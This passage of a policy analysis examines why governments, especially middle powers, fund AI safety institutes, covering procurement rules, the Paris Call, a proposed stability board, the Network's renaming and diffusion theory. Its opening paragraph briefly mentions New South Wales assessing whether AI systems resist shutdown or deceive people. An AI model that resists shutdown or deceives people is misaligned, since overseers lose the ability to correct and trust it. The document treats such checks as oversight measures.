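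Purchasing rules have advanced further than legislation. Japan's 2026 guideline on government use of generative AI makes suppliers fill in check sheets and requires checks before release and after major model updates. It applies only to companies that sell to the state, but it is strict for them because Japanese firms treat ministry guidance as an instruction, an expert there told Schwab and colleagues. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to assess whether an AI system resists being shut down or deceives people. Bank supervisors have similar leverage because a bank that ignores their advice may risk its licence.

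A government that wants its institute's tests to matter could give them to purchasing offices now. Schwab and colleagues do not say how much the Japanese institute contributed to the check sheets, but it would be a natural author. Using the tests this way would let an institute influence what its own country buys, but it would affect what developers build only if enough buyers asked for the same thing.

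### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, believes that trying to influence developers from outside is a mistake. Leicht (2026), in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, describes AI safety advocates who treat middle powers as a lever on American AI development, and thinks the idea was always flawed and is becoming untenable. His case has several parts:

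- The EU's AI Act was the leading attempt to constrain foreign developers through domestic law, and it is unpopular, late and slower than the technology.
- Treaties cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity.
- Technology rules used to spread across borders when few politicians were paying attention. AI is now too prominent for that.
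- The attempt backfires. As *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* summarises his position, open talk of constraining the United States from outside has made Washington reject international governance more forcefully, and leads advocates to work against their own countries' narrow interests.

Leicht concludes that these states should govern how people use AI within their borders. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, add that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht has since argued that they should build frontier models together. If they succeeded, they would no longer be outsiders, but that would take years and cost far more than an institute.

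Events in 2026 have mostly supported his view of Washington. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed new structures of global governance the next day. The companies have been more receptive. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, notes that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards are mostly consumers of AI, but that several leading American developers also want global rules. A middle power may therefore be able to influence OpenAI or Anthropic without persuading the White House, at least until the company and the White House disagree.

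Schwab and colleagues respond that most of the governments in their data have already done what Leicht recommends. Of the evaluation provisions, 43 apply to organisations that deploy AI and 40 to its providers. Ninety prohibitions cover a use of AI, while only 24 cover a capability. The researchers add that governments can close many of the gaps domestically without waiting for an international agreement, for example by requiring someone to act on an institute's findings.

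The literature that Schwab and colleagues review contains two further replies. Hodes expects convergence through practice, in which voluntary commitments become shared assessments and then market expectations that work much like regulation. If several sizeable economies made the same demands when buying AI, they would change what is profitable for developers, wherever those developers are based. Iradukunda suggests that a country without power over developers could share its records of serious incidents with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. A Korean or Canadian finding could then have consequences in the EU that it would not have at home. Iradukunda acknowledges that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda and the methods.

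Leicht's critique weakens the case for treaties much more than the case for institutes. An institute team that tests AI systems a hospital is about to buy is governing deployment, which he favors. The critique does count against an institute whose main justification is that it will one day help write binding rules for American laboratories.

### When a company can split its markets

The dispute over Hodes's and Leicht's predictions depends partly on whether a company that obeys a strict rule in one market will obey it everywhere. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread this way. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to satisfy European regulators, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else.

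Christoph argues that companies need not apply the EU's AI rules worldwide, because they can sell the same trained model everywhere and give only their European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. Keeping two levels of compliance is cheap because writing documents costs little compared with training the model. Frontier models may be an exception if a rule requires changes to the model itself. Iradukunda thinks this is already the case with the safety measures in the EU's code of practice. They apply to the model rather than to particular products, and maintaining a separate version for each market is costly, so the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

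Both can be right, because rules differ in what they require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applying a European safety rule in the rest of the world would cost a developer US$20 million a year in lost sales. If a separate European version costs US$5 million a year to maintain, the company will apply the rule only in Europe and save US$15 million a year. If the separate version costs US$60 million a year because the company has to train and test a second model, applying the rule everywhere is cheaper.

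The Fable episode partly supports each side. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two levels of safeguards, which supports Christoph's view. But Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice when the American order came, which suggests that dividing customers by country is harder than it sounds, though it would presumably be easier with a few months' warning.

A smaller country also risks losing companies. If a developer earns US$10 million a year in Canada and a rule that applies only there costs it US$15 million, it will stop selling there. Canada therefore gains more from shaping a rule that Europe, Japan and Korea also apply than from writing its own. This is a decent argument for working on common standards, and a better one than that Canadian rules might spread by themselves.

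The effects of testing spread more easily than legal duties do, because a developer that learns of a weakness may well fix it in every market, even where no law requires it. This influences the product but does not make anyone else adopt the test.

### The Paris Call

Governments have also tried to agree on rules at the political level, with more urgency after the incidents of 2026. On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with the heads of ten companies. A Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Global News also lists Japan as a signatory, probably by mistake, since Japan is not on the list that A Haber attributes to the Canadian government.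 The mistake may have arisen because Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about the meeting and Sakana AI is Japanese.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, responsibility for everyone involved in AI, and better information sharing with early warnings. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Signatories will also work towards a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people can compare models.

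The institutes' technical work could matter most in the repository. Someone will have to decide what goes into the format, which is nearly the same question as the one in the Canadian paper on sharing and the one the Network has not resolved about report templates. If the signatories turn to the Network, a method could move from shared practice to something that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to use, without passing through a standards body. There is no public sign yet that the signatories have done so.

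Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, and that Takaichi cited Japan's institute while stressing that states could monitor models in different ways. But states did not need an institute to join. Of the six that signed, only Canada and France belong to the Network in their own right. Norway and Finland have been at least as active as Canada. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders published a two-page proposal for worldwide oversight in September, and IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* says that more than twenty other countries joined them in proposing compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI. When Norway's prime minister first contacted Mark Carney about the idea, he received a reply within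 ten minutes saying that Canada would join.

A state can help set the political agenda without an institute, through its leader's contacts and a well-drafted text. Taking part may be harder once the agenda is turned into test protocols, but small countries can hire or borrow experts for a negotiation, as they do in other technical fields.

The statement is voluntary, and the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to it but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. Canada's government has not given anyone that job. Martin-Bariteau cited the families in Tumbler Ridge as people who know the limits of voluntary standards.

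### A stability board for AI

In September 2026, Carney proposed a "global technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Carney chaired that body from 2011 to 2018. AI minister Evan Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said the board would evaluate models before release to check that they do what their makers intend, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

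The Financial Stability Board is of limited use as a model for AI. It has no legal power over banks, but it works because its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators that do have such power at home, and because the countries with the largest banks belong to it. Most AI safety institutes can't order a company to do anything, and the country with the most frontier developers opposes a global regulator. The Financial Stability Board also doesn't inspect banks itself, so a board that tested AI models would be closer to a joint laboratory. It would need either its own testers and access to models or the help of national institutes.

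If the board relied on national institutes for testing, Canada could offer its own and would probably have more say over the methods than a member that sent only diplomats. This may be one reason Ottawa is expanding the institute while it campaigns for the board, though ministers have not said so.

The campaign has produced little so far. In November, Carney called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). He had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the day before he raised AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Canadian summary of their talks mentions stronger cooperation but no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly, but would not say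 whether the board was definitely going to be created.

The G7 is an awkward place to create such a body. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the G7's digital ministers could agree in May 2026 only that AI poses "certain risks", and that the United States takes over the presidency in 2027. The G20, which includes China, created the Financial Stability Board at its 2009 London summit. Britain will chair the G20 again in 2027, and Burnham wants AI to be prominent on the agenda, but any decision there would need American and Chinese consent.

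## Diplomatic standing and membership among allies

Canada's institute might be worth its cost even if the stability board never meets and no standard ever includes a Canadian test. Its director knows the directors abroad, its staff may hear of a problem before the public does, and ministers can point to it when they want an ally's attention. On this view, an institute gives a country a place among its allies, and with it relationships, information and reputation, whatever happens to AI rules.

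This argument avoids the free-rider problem better than most. A confidential briefing is what economists call a club good, because members of a group can share it at almost no extra cost and still keep it from everyone else. A country can benefit from a repaired chatbot without paying for the repair, but it cannot read a confidential British report unless Britain sends it one. The argument also explains why a government with no hope of matching the British institute might still want a small one, since even a small institute can qualify it for membership.

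Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that an Indian institute "would ensure India's continued involvement in these conversations", including at the next summit, in France. They also expected companies to support it, because national testing expertise could help prevent burdensome regulation and make Indian practice compatible with foreign markets.

### A seat at the table

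These conversations began at Bletchley Park and continued at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain organised in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed a Statement of Intent there to develop best practice, share testing resources, exchange findings and jointly monitor harms and incidents. The Network grew out of that statement.

South Korea had no institute when it hosted the signing, and opened one six months later. France opened its institute in January 2025, a month before it hosted the Paris summit. Judging by the timing, hosting probably helped to produce both institutes, because a government that invites others to cooperate through such bodies looks foolish without one. Membership in the Network has since been of some use to Korea. When the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, Korea raised its worry about sudden American restrictions with the other institutes,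 several of which shared it.

Kenya wanted to give Africa a seat in the international AI safety network, where it had none. Its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the network's launch in San Francisco in November 2024. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports his hope that shared approaches to safety would "ensure the benefits of innovation are accessible to all nations". It also gives a defensive reason for taking part, that fragmented governance could hinder innovation and create vulnerabilities. Kenya also wants to change its reputation, and Thigo describes the country as "moving from being merely a user to a creator of technology", according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*.

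Kenya got its seat through diplomacy, as Opoku describes in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. Thigo joined the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI in October 2023. In March 2024 President William Ruto made him the first technology envoy of any African country, and that month Kenya co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, urges other governments to "secure seats at the tables that matter". His evidence supports the value of a technically fluent diplomat, but none of the steps he describes involved a testing laboratory.

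Members of the Network take part in its joint tests and can object to guidance before it is published. Membership also saves negotiation, since ten members would need 45 separate agreements to link every pair. The Network publishes its guidance and many of its results, so non-members miss the discussion but can still get most of the documents.

### What allies tell each other

Some governments have signed bilateral agreements on top of their membership, and these come closer to a benefit that outsiders cannot have.

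| Agreement | What the partners promise | What they only promise to explore |
|---|---|---|
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Information on frontier capabilities, research findings, work on best practice | Staff exchanges |
| Canada–South Korea, July 2026 | Information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations; regular consultations | Joint development of testing tools |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | Regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and emerging risks; sensitive reporting through Five Eyes channels; work on common standards | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |

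The Canadian–Korean agreement is the least exclusive. The announced terms do not cover confidential reports or access to models, and a third country could learn much of what Canada and Korea will exchange by reading what they publish. The agreement gives each institute a standing contact to answer questions and lists AI-generated content as a shared concern. Kim, the Korean institute's head, said that AI safety "is a challenge that no single nation can meet on its own", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Solomon spent much of his statement praising Korea's semiconductors and manufacturing, which suggests that he also saw the signing as a way to court an industrial partner.

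The British agreement offers Canada more. The two governments announced it on 13 October 2026 while Solomon was visiting London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The Cabinet Office says that the partners will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", referring to the long-standing intelligence-sharing arrangements among the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Through these channels, the partners could share a finding that a certain technique makes a model write working attack code months before anyone is willing to publish it, or even if nobody ever is. Singapore, Japan and Korea belong to the Network but not to the Five Eyes.

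Canada did not need an institute to join the Five Eyes, which weakens the entry-ticket view. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes but not to the Network, and a British warning could still reach it through the alliance's channels. Korea could not join the Five Eyes by spending more on testing. Canada and Britain also announced their partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, six months before the Canadian institute opened.

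A defender of the institute can reply that a secure channel is of little use unless someone at the other end understands the message. Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations also need a team on each side. This is the best argument for an institute as a diplomatic asset, because the institute and the alliance each make the other more useful. But Canada's cyber centre could employ the same few people, and Britain may have promised a developer not to pass on what it found. There is no public example yet of a warning that reached Ottawa because of the agreement.

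### Hosts and go-betweens

A state can also gain standing by hosting international talks. Japan did so in 2023, when its G7 presidency produced the Hiroshima Process, but the presidency rotates and the next hosts have their own priorities. In 2025, Canada held the presidency and had its own AI safety institute, yet the G7's statement on AI and prosperity concentrated almost entirely on benefits. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls this a significant pivot away from the group's earlier attention to risk and attributes it mainly to the Trump administration's influence.

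Singapore is attempting the harder task of staying useful to both the United States and China. In Beijing on 21 November 2026, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he wanted Singapore to be a place where American, Chinese and other technologies "can be showcased, can be deployed", according to The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*. By then, Singapore's media and technology regulator had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, to match the two countries' AI governance frameworks point by point. The aim, as with Singapore's earlier matching of the American framework, was to spare companies duplicate work.

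Singapore has a plain commercial motive, and the benefit stays in the country. In September, Tan Kiat How, a minister of state, compared the plan with Singapore's rise as a financial centre, which depended on foreigners' confidence in doing business there, not the size of the home market. He spoke at a forum on ties with China, where he also called for common ground on evaluation and incident reporting "so that competition does not become recklessness" (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Two days later the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that any lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, and suggested a framework convention on AI safeguards (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

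Singapore's position between the United States and China is getting harder to maintain. In December 2025 it became a founding signatory of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. In 2026 China invited it to join the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington was preparing to tell a dozen countries that joining the Chinese body would exclude them from Pax Silica. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, told parliament in September that comparing such initiatives one to one was not very meaningful, and that what mattered was Singapore's overall relationship with each partner. She did not say whether Singapore would accept China's invitation.

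The safety institute probably explains only a small part of this. The regulator built the testing framework and ran the matching exercises, while the institute is based at a university. The institute does add some credibility, since a country that offers itself as neutral ground for testing should be able to run tests, and Singapore's institute has led joint exercises with Britain and Korea. But it is hard to find an American or Chinese official who gives that as a reason for trusting Singapore.

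### When the United States changed course

If a country funds an institute to gain a place among allies, the institute's value depends on what those allies want from the group. American aims changed within a year. When the Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's first meeting in November 2024, NIST said that the United States hoped to address "some of the most pressing challenges in AI safety". Seven months later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed the American institute's name and mission. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complains of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The renamed centre would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but its diplomatic role changed a great deal. It was now to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American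 technologies by foreign governments" and to ensure American dominance of international standards. Several of its partners in the Network were writing or considering such regulation.

The Network dropped "safety" from its name that December, at a meeting the US centre hosted in San Diego. It is not publicly known who asked for this. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's "evolving priorities". Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, report seeing a draft that described a "re-focus". Circumstantial evidence suggests that the US asked for the change. It had already removed the word from the name of its own institute, and it would remove it from the name of NIST's consortium of outside experts the following May. The American agency also prefers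 to describe its work as "measurement". But Britain had taken "safety" out of its institute's name early in 2025 and became the Network's coordinator when the name changed, so it may have wanted the change just as much.

The other members accepted the new name and changed little at home. UK AISI still listed all ten members in July 2026. The Canadian, Korean and Singaporean institutes kept "Safety" in their names, and Australia had announced a new AI Safety Institute only weeks before the Network dropped the word. The simplest explanation is that the members cared more about keeping the Americans involved than about the Network's name. This supports the entry-ticket view only weakly, because accepting a new name required almost nothing of them.

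The Network's members also took their disagreements elsewhere, most clearly over the Finnish and Norwegian call for worldwide oversight of AI in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission among those who endorsed the call, and the United States, Britain and France among those who did not. The members continued comparing test methods despite this split. Keeping such disputes out of the Network makes it durable but also a poor place to settle questions that matter to ministers, so states should be willing to spend less on a seat.

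Britain went furthest to accommodate Washington. Like the United States, it declined to sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes British policy that year as a sharp turn towards American priorities. This did not guarantee Britain access to American models. In September 2026, reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The British institute said in a letter that month that nobody outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

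Talks followed, and in October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a long relationship built on trust, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The relationship probably helped to restore access, but it had not prevented the interruption. Canada learns less through its new channel to London whenever the British institute has no models to test.

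### Whether a seat requires an institute

Kenya and Australia joined the Network without an institute, while India announced one in January 2025 but is not a member. India also signed the Bletchley declaration and hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, though it may never have asked to join the Network. Germany and Italy signed the Statement of Intent in Seoul but take part only through the European Union. NIST now describes the Network as made up of "government bodies", which is a broad category. For the founding members, good relations with the United States, the first chair, seem to be a better guide to who was admitted than having an institute.

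China's experience suggests the same. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as their country's version of an AI safety institute. It links existing universities, state research centres and ministry think tanks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main function was to represent China abroad and that it showed few signs of testing models itself, though some of its member bodies do. They think the government supports it mostly out of a wish to take part in global discussions. China has frontier developers, so its motives differ from Canada's. But its case shows that a state seeking only representation can manage with a minimal organisation and some well-connected professors. It also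 shows that such a body does not guarantee admission to every international group, since China remains outside the Network.

A natural objection is that joining the Network does not guarantee any benefit from it. Kenya is not among the delegations that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed at the Network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. One absence proves little, and Kenya did contribute to the joint tests published that month. But Kenyans graded answers in tests that others had designed, which is consistent with the objection. A member with no competent testers waits for requests, whereas having five would let it volunteer to write a paper or lead an exercise.

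An office of five testers would be enough for a government that only wants a place at its allies' meetings. It could read the reports, grade answers in its own languages and send someone to the meetings. The government would need a laboratory for closed frontier models only if it wanted other countries to seek it out, as they seek out Britain. After the British institute showed in April 2026 what Anthropic's Mythos could do, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Australia signed its agreement with Britain the next month. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, spoke of "strengthening cooperation with democracies" and combining expertise,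 but Australia's institute was new and most of the expertise was Britain's. Britain earned its reputation by doing work that other countries cannot do for themselves, which costs far more than running a small office.

### Whether standing in AI helps elsewhere

The most ambitious version of the argument holds that a good reputation in AI safety helps a country with trade, security or votes at the UN. Canada's experience offers little support for this. It has belonged to the Network since the start, alongside the US centre. In August 2026 it pulled out of trade talks with the United States, after which President Trump tried to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America", according to Narcity. Joint work on benchmarks could not reasonably be expected to rescue a trade negotiation, so the claim that it brings benefits outside AI safety has to be much more modest.

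On 23 September, Solomon told reporters that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" for regulation of AI safety. When asked whether Canada was taking a leading role, he pointed to planned rules on chatbots and a C$150 million investment in the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI who was about to address the UN Security Council (Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The report does not record him mentioning the institute. If the minister responsible for the institute did not mention it when asked about Canada's role, it is probably not the main source of Canada's standing.

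Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, linked AI with a larger diplomatic aim when he endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call on a trip where he was also seeking a Security Council seat for Australia. He argued that middle-sized nations should have more say over AI and other new challenges. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reports that he was also proud to hear Apple's executive chair, Tim Cook, call Australia's social media policies "world leading". But that reputation came from a law setting an age limit for social media, and he could have signed the call without an institute, as the leaders of Kazakhstan and Türkiye did.

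Kenya's general diplomacy seems to have given it influence in AI, rather than the reverse. It joined the UN advisory body a year before the Network existed. In December 2025 it hosted the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi and secured the first UN resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI, after which Thigo said that Africa "cannot afford to be an observer in this transformation". In July 2026 a Kenyan university, JKUAT, became a founding member of a UN-supported network that trains people in AI (JKUAT, 2026). Membership of the safety Network may have added to the impression that Kenya belongs in such groups, but Kenya was gaining these positions anyway.

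Supporters can fairly answer that goodwill is hard to trace. Officials who have worked together on one problem cooperate more readily on the next, and the disputes this prevents go unreported. There are also signs that cooperation on AI safety itself is deepening. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, named Canada as a partner on model evaluation and early warnings, and Solomon was able to gather G20 ministers to discuss AI safety. An ally that gave way on some other matter and named the AI work as a reason would settle the larger claim, but such a case is hard to find.

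## The view that the institutes are imitation or industrial policy

The motives examined so far assume that governments founded institutes to make AI safer, test it, shape its rules or gain standing among allies. Sceptics can offer less flattering explanations. Ministers may have copied Britain because serious countries were expected to have an AI safety institute in 2024. They may have wanted to help their own AI companies under a more respectable name. Or they may have needed something cheap to announce to a worried public, and had researchers at home who would welcome the money.

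Named critics who argue all of this in print are hard to find, and the criticisms in circulation are milder. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, report complaints that the institutes specialise too narrowly, duplicate existing bodies and get too close to the companies they test. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, adds the fear of "regulatory capture", in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to watch, but does not name anyone who holds it.

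Nobody seems to have published a study in which officials explain why they founded an institute, and Araujo and colleagues put that question outside their scope. That leaves public statements, which are a fairly good guide to industrial motives but a poor one to imitation, because ministers have little reason to hide a wish to help local firms and are unlikely to admit copying.

### Four ways a policy can spread

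In *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) asked why so many countries adopted free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. They say that a policy diffuses when one government's decision depends systematically on what other governments have already chosen, and not when each government responds separately to its own circumstances. They describe four routes of diffusion, and the right-hand column applies each one to the institutes.

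| Route | How it works | What it would look like here |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A powerful state changes the costs and benefits for a weaker one, or controls the expertise it needs | Washington or London rewards states that found an institute, and the most dependent states go first |
| Competition | A state fears losing exports or investment to a rival that has already acted | South Korea founds an institute because Japan's is helping Japanese firms to sell AI |
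| Learning | Results elsewhere change a government's beliefs about what works | Governments see the British institute catch dangerous flaws, then build their own |
| Emulation | A state adopts what its peers or leading experts consider proper, without knowing whether it works | Governments adopt the name before they have staff or a clear task |

Coercion has the least evidence behind it. The United States had a channel for pressure, because its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the Network in Seoul, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts. But Simmons and colleagues also require that the powerful state wanted the policy and that the states adopting it depended on that state. There is no public sign that Washington threatened or paid anyone to open an institute, and institutes elsewhere stayed open after the Trump administration turned against the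 word "safety" in 2025. A softer kind of coercion, in which other states gather around a leading state's approach, may explain why the Network's guidance looks so American, but it doesn't explain why Canada pays for an institute.

Competition fits South Korea better. When the government announced its plan in May 2024, Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* reported that one of the plan's two aims was to secure leadership in the global AI race, and noted that the United States, Britain and Japan had already acted. Myuhng-Joo Kim, the institute's director, later described intense competition among countries to take the lead in AI safety. In the theory, though, states compete for tangible benefits that arrive fairly soon. Simmons and colleagues cite investment treaties, which developing countries were much more likely to sign once their rivals for trade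 and investment had signed. Nobody has shown that foreign customers prefer Korean chatbots because Korea has an institute, so this rivalry may be mostly about prestige.

### Copying a decision and copying a result

Learning and emulation are harder to tell apart, because in both one government copies another. A government that is learning responds to results, so successes abroad should come before adoption at home. Japan opened its institute three months after Britain announced the first one, which left little time for results. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, after two years of British testing, so learning is a more plausible explanation there.

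Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister sees a 30 per cent chance that a national institute is worth having. She then hears that the British institute has caught a serious flaw before a model's release. If such news is four times as likely in a world where institutes are worthwhile (80 per cent against 20 per cent), she should raise her estimate to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 per cent.

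Suppose she hears only that Britain has founded an institute, and that governments do this 60 per cent of the time when it is a good idea and 40 per cent of the time when it is not. Her estimate should rise to only 39 per cent. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with such a body. If she treated them as seven independent judgments, each as informative as Britain's, her estimate would reach 88 per cent. But if the other six had simply followed Britain, it should stay at 39 per cent. Economists call the result of such mistakes herd behaviour. Simmons and colleagues note that it can lead everyone to a poor choice even when each follower behaves sensibly.

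Some states certainly followed others. Araujo and colleagues write that the British process leading to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan, which they call the first wave. Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia all chose the name "AI Safety Institute". Their tasks are also similar. South Korea's institute has an office for policy and external cooperation, another for evaluation and a research laboratory, a structure similar to the list of functions that Araujo and colleagues drew from the first wave.

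Singapore relabelled its Digital Trust Centre as a safety institute in 2024, but the centre's work predates the fashion for such institutes, so the country copied little more than the name. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates the centre to June 2022, more than a year before Bletchley, and lists testing and safe model design among its research areas.

The later changes of name count against imitation. Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and most other governments did not follow. Other institutes' work may have changed more than their names. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports Kim's view that institutes were moving from theoretical threats posed by the underlying models to security risks such as malicious use. Britain and the United States had already made that shift,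 but testers would have made it without their example, because models were getting better at hacking.

Copying can also be sensible. A government with ten specialists saves time by adopting an existing design, and institutes with similar tasks can run joint tests. Simmons and colleagues concede that learning shades into emulation when governments take their cues from a few familiar countries. One study they introduce found that rich countries cutting public employment in the 1980s and 1990s responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that large public sectors helped it. To show that they learned, governments would therefore need to have considered the case against an institute too. India came closest to doing this publicly. Mohanty and Bharadwaj examined whether it needed one, and the government planned a consultation before it announced its institute.

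Imitation therefore explains much of what the institutes look like, and why Japan's came so early. It explains less well why governments kept them after both originators had changed course.

### Helping companies at home

The industrial motive is much easier to document than imitation, at least in South Korea. In 2024 the government gave the planned institute three goals, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. Two concerned scientific understanding and policy, and the third was to help domestic AI companies ensure safety. On its website, the institute goes further and promises to help those companies become competitive and enter the global market. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* lists a consulting service among the institute's main responsibilities, along with responding to national security risks.

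Kim made the same promise at the opening ceremony. According to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*, he said there would be "no obstacles when Korean AI companies go global" and that his institute would be collaborative, not regulatory. The same day, 24 Korean companies, universities and other bodies formed a consortium around the institute to share solutions, so that safety rules would not hold companies back. Kim also hoped that Korea's AI law, which parliament had not yet passed, would be compatible with the EU's.

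Kim's use of the word "sherpa" has changed. In January 2025 he called himself a sherpa who would help companies over the barriers to offering AI services worldwide (Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*). By July 2026, when he signed the agreement with Canada, the sherpa was guiding everyone "toward a safe AI era". A sceptic will give more weight to the earlier version, because Kim gave it to a Korean newspaper and not in a diplomatic press release. "Not a regulator" can reassure industry, but it is also accurate, since few institutes have any power to enforce rules.

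Japan is nearly as open about its aims. Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) opens with the aim to "both address risks and drive innovation". The work it describes includes:

- a working group of more than 30 organisations that tries out safety assessments in fields such as robotics and healthcare;
- guides for companies that appoint a chief AI officer, which treat the return on investment and the reduction of risk together;
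- a study of how to certify AI products, with the goal of "formulating a winning scenario for Japan".

Certification is the most clearly commercial item. If foreign buyers and regulators accept a Japanese certificate, a Japanese robot maker does not have to pay to repeat the same tests in Europe. As part of the study, the institute's staff met standards bodies and officials in Britain, France, Germany and elsewhere.

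The Japanese institute's position in government suggests the same. Its secretariat belongs to a body that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee, and which the institute now calls the Innovation Platform Agency, according to its overview, Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of Sompo, an insurance company, which ties the institute more to businesses that use AI than to those that build it. Japan AI Safety Institute also reports that companies on one of the institute's task forces complained of vague concepts and standards and found it hard to decide how much to invest in safety. Clearer standards could benefit an insurer or a robot maker, as well as their customers.

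Singapore wants foreigners to do their AI business there, and its ministers say so. India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that also pays for computing power and start-ups. Araujo and colleagues expected a later wave of institutes to pay more attention to innovation, and thought this could appeal to developing countries. They noted that Indian debate centred on AI in health, education and agriculture. Mohanty and Bharadwaj, who support an Indian institute, made an industrial argument for it, suggesting that it could prevent burdensome regulation. But the Indian institute has published too little to show whether it mainly serves companies.

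### When promotion and safety conflict

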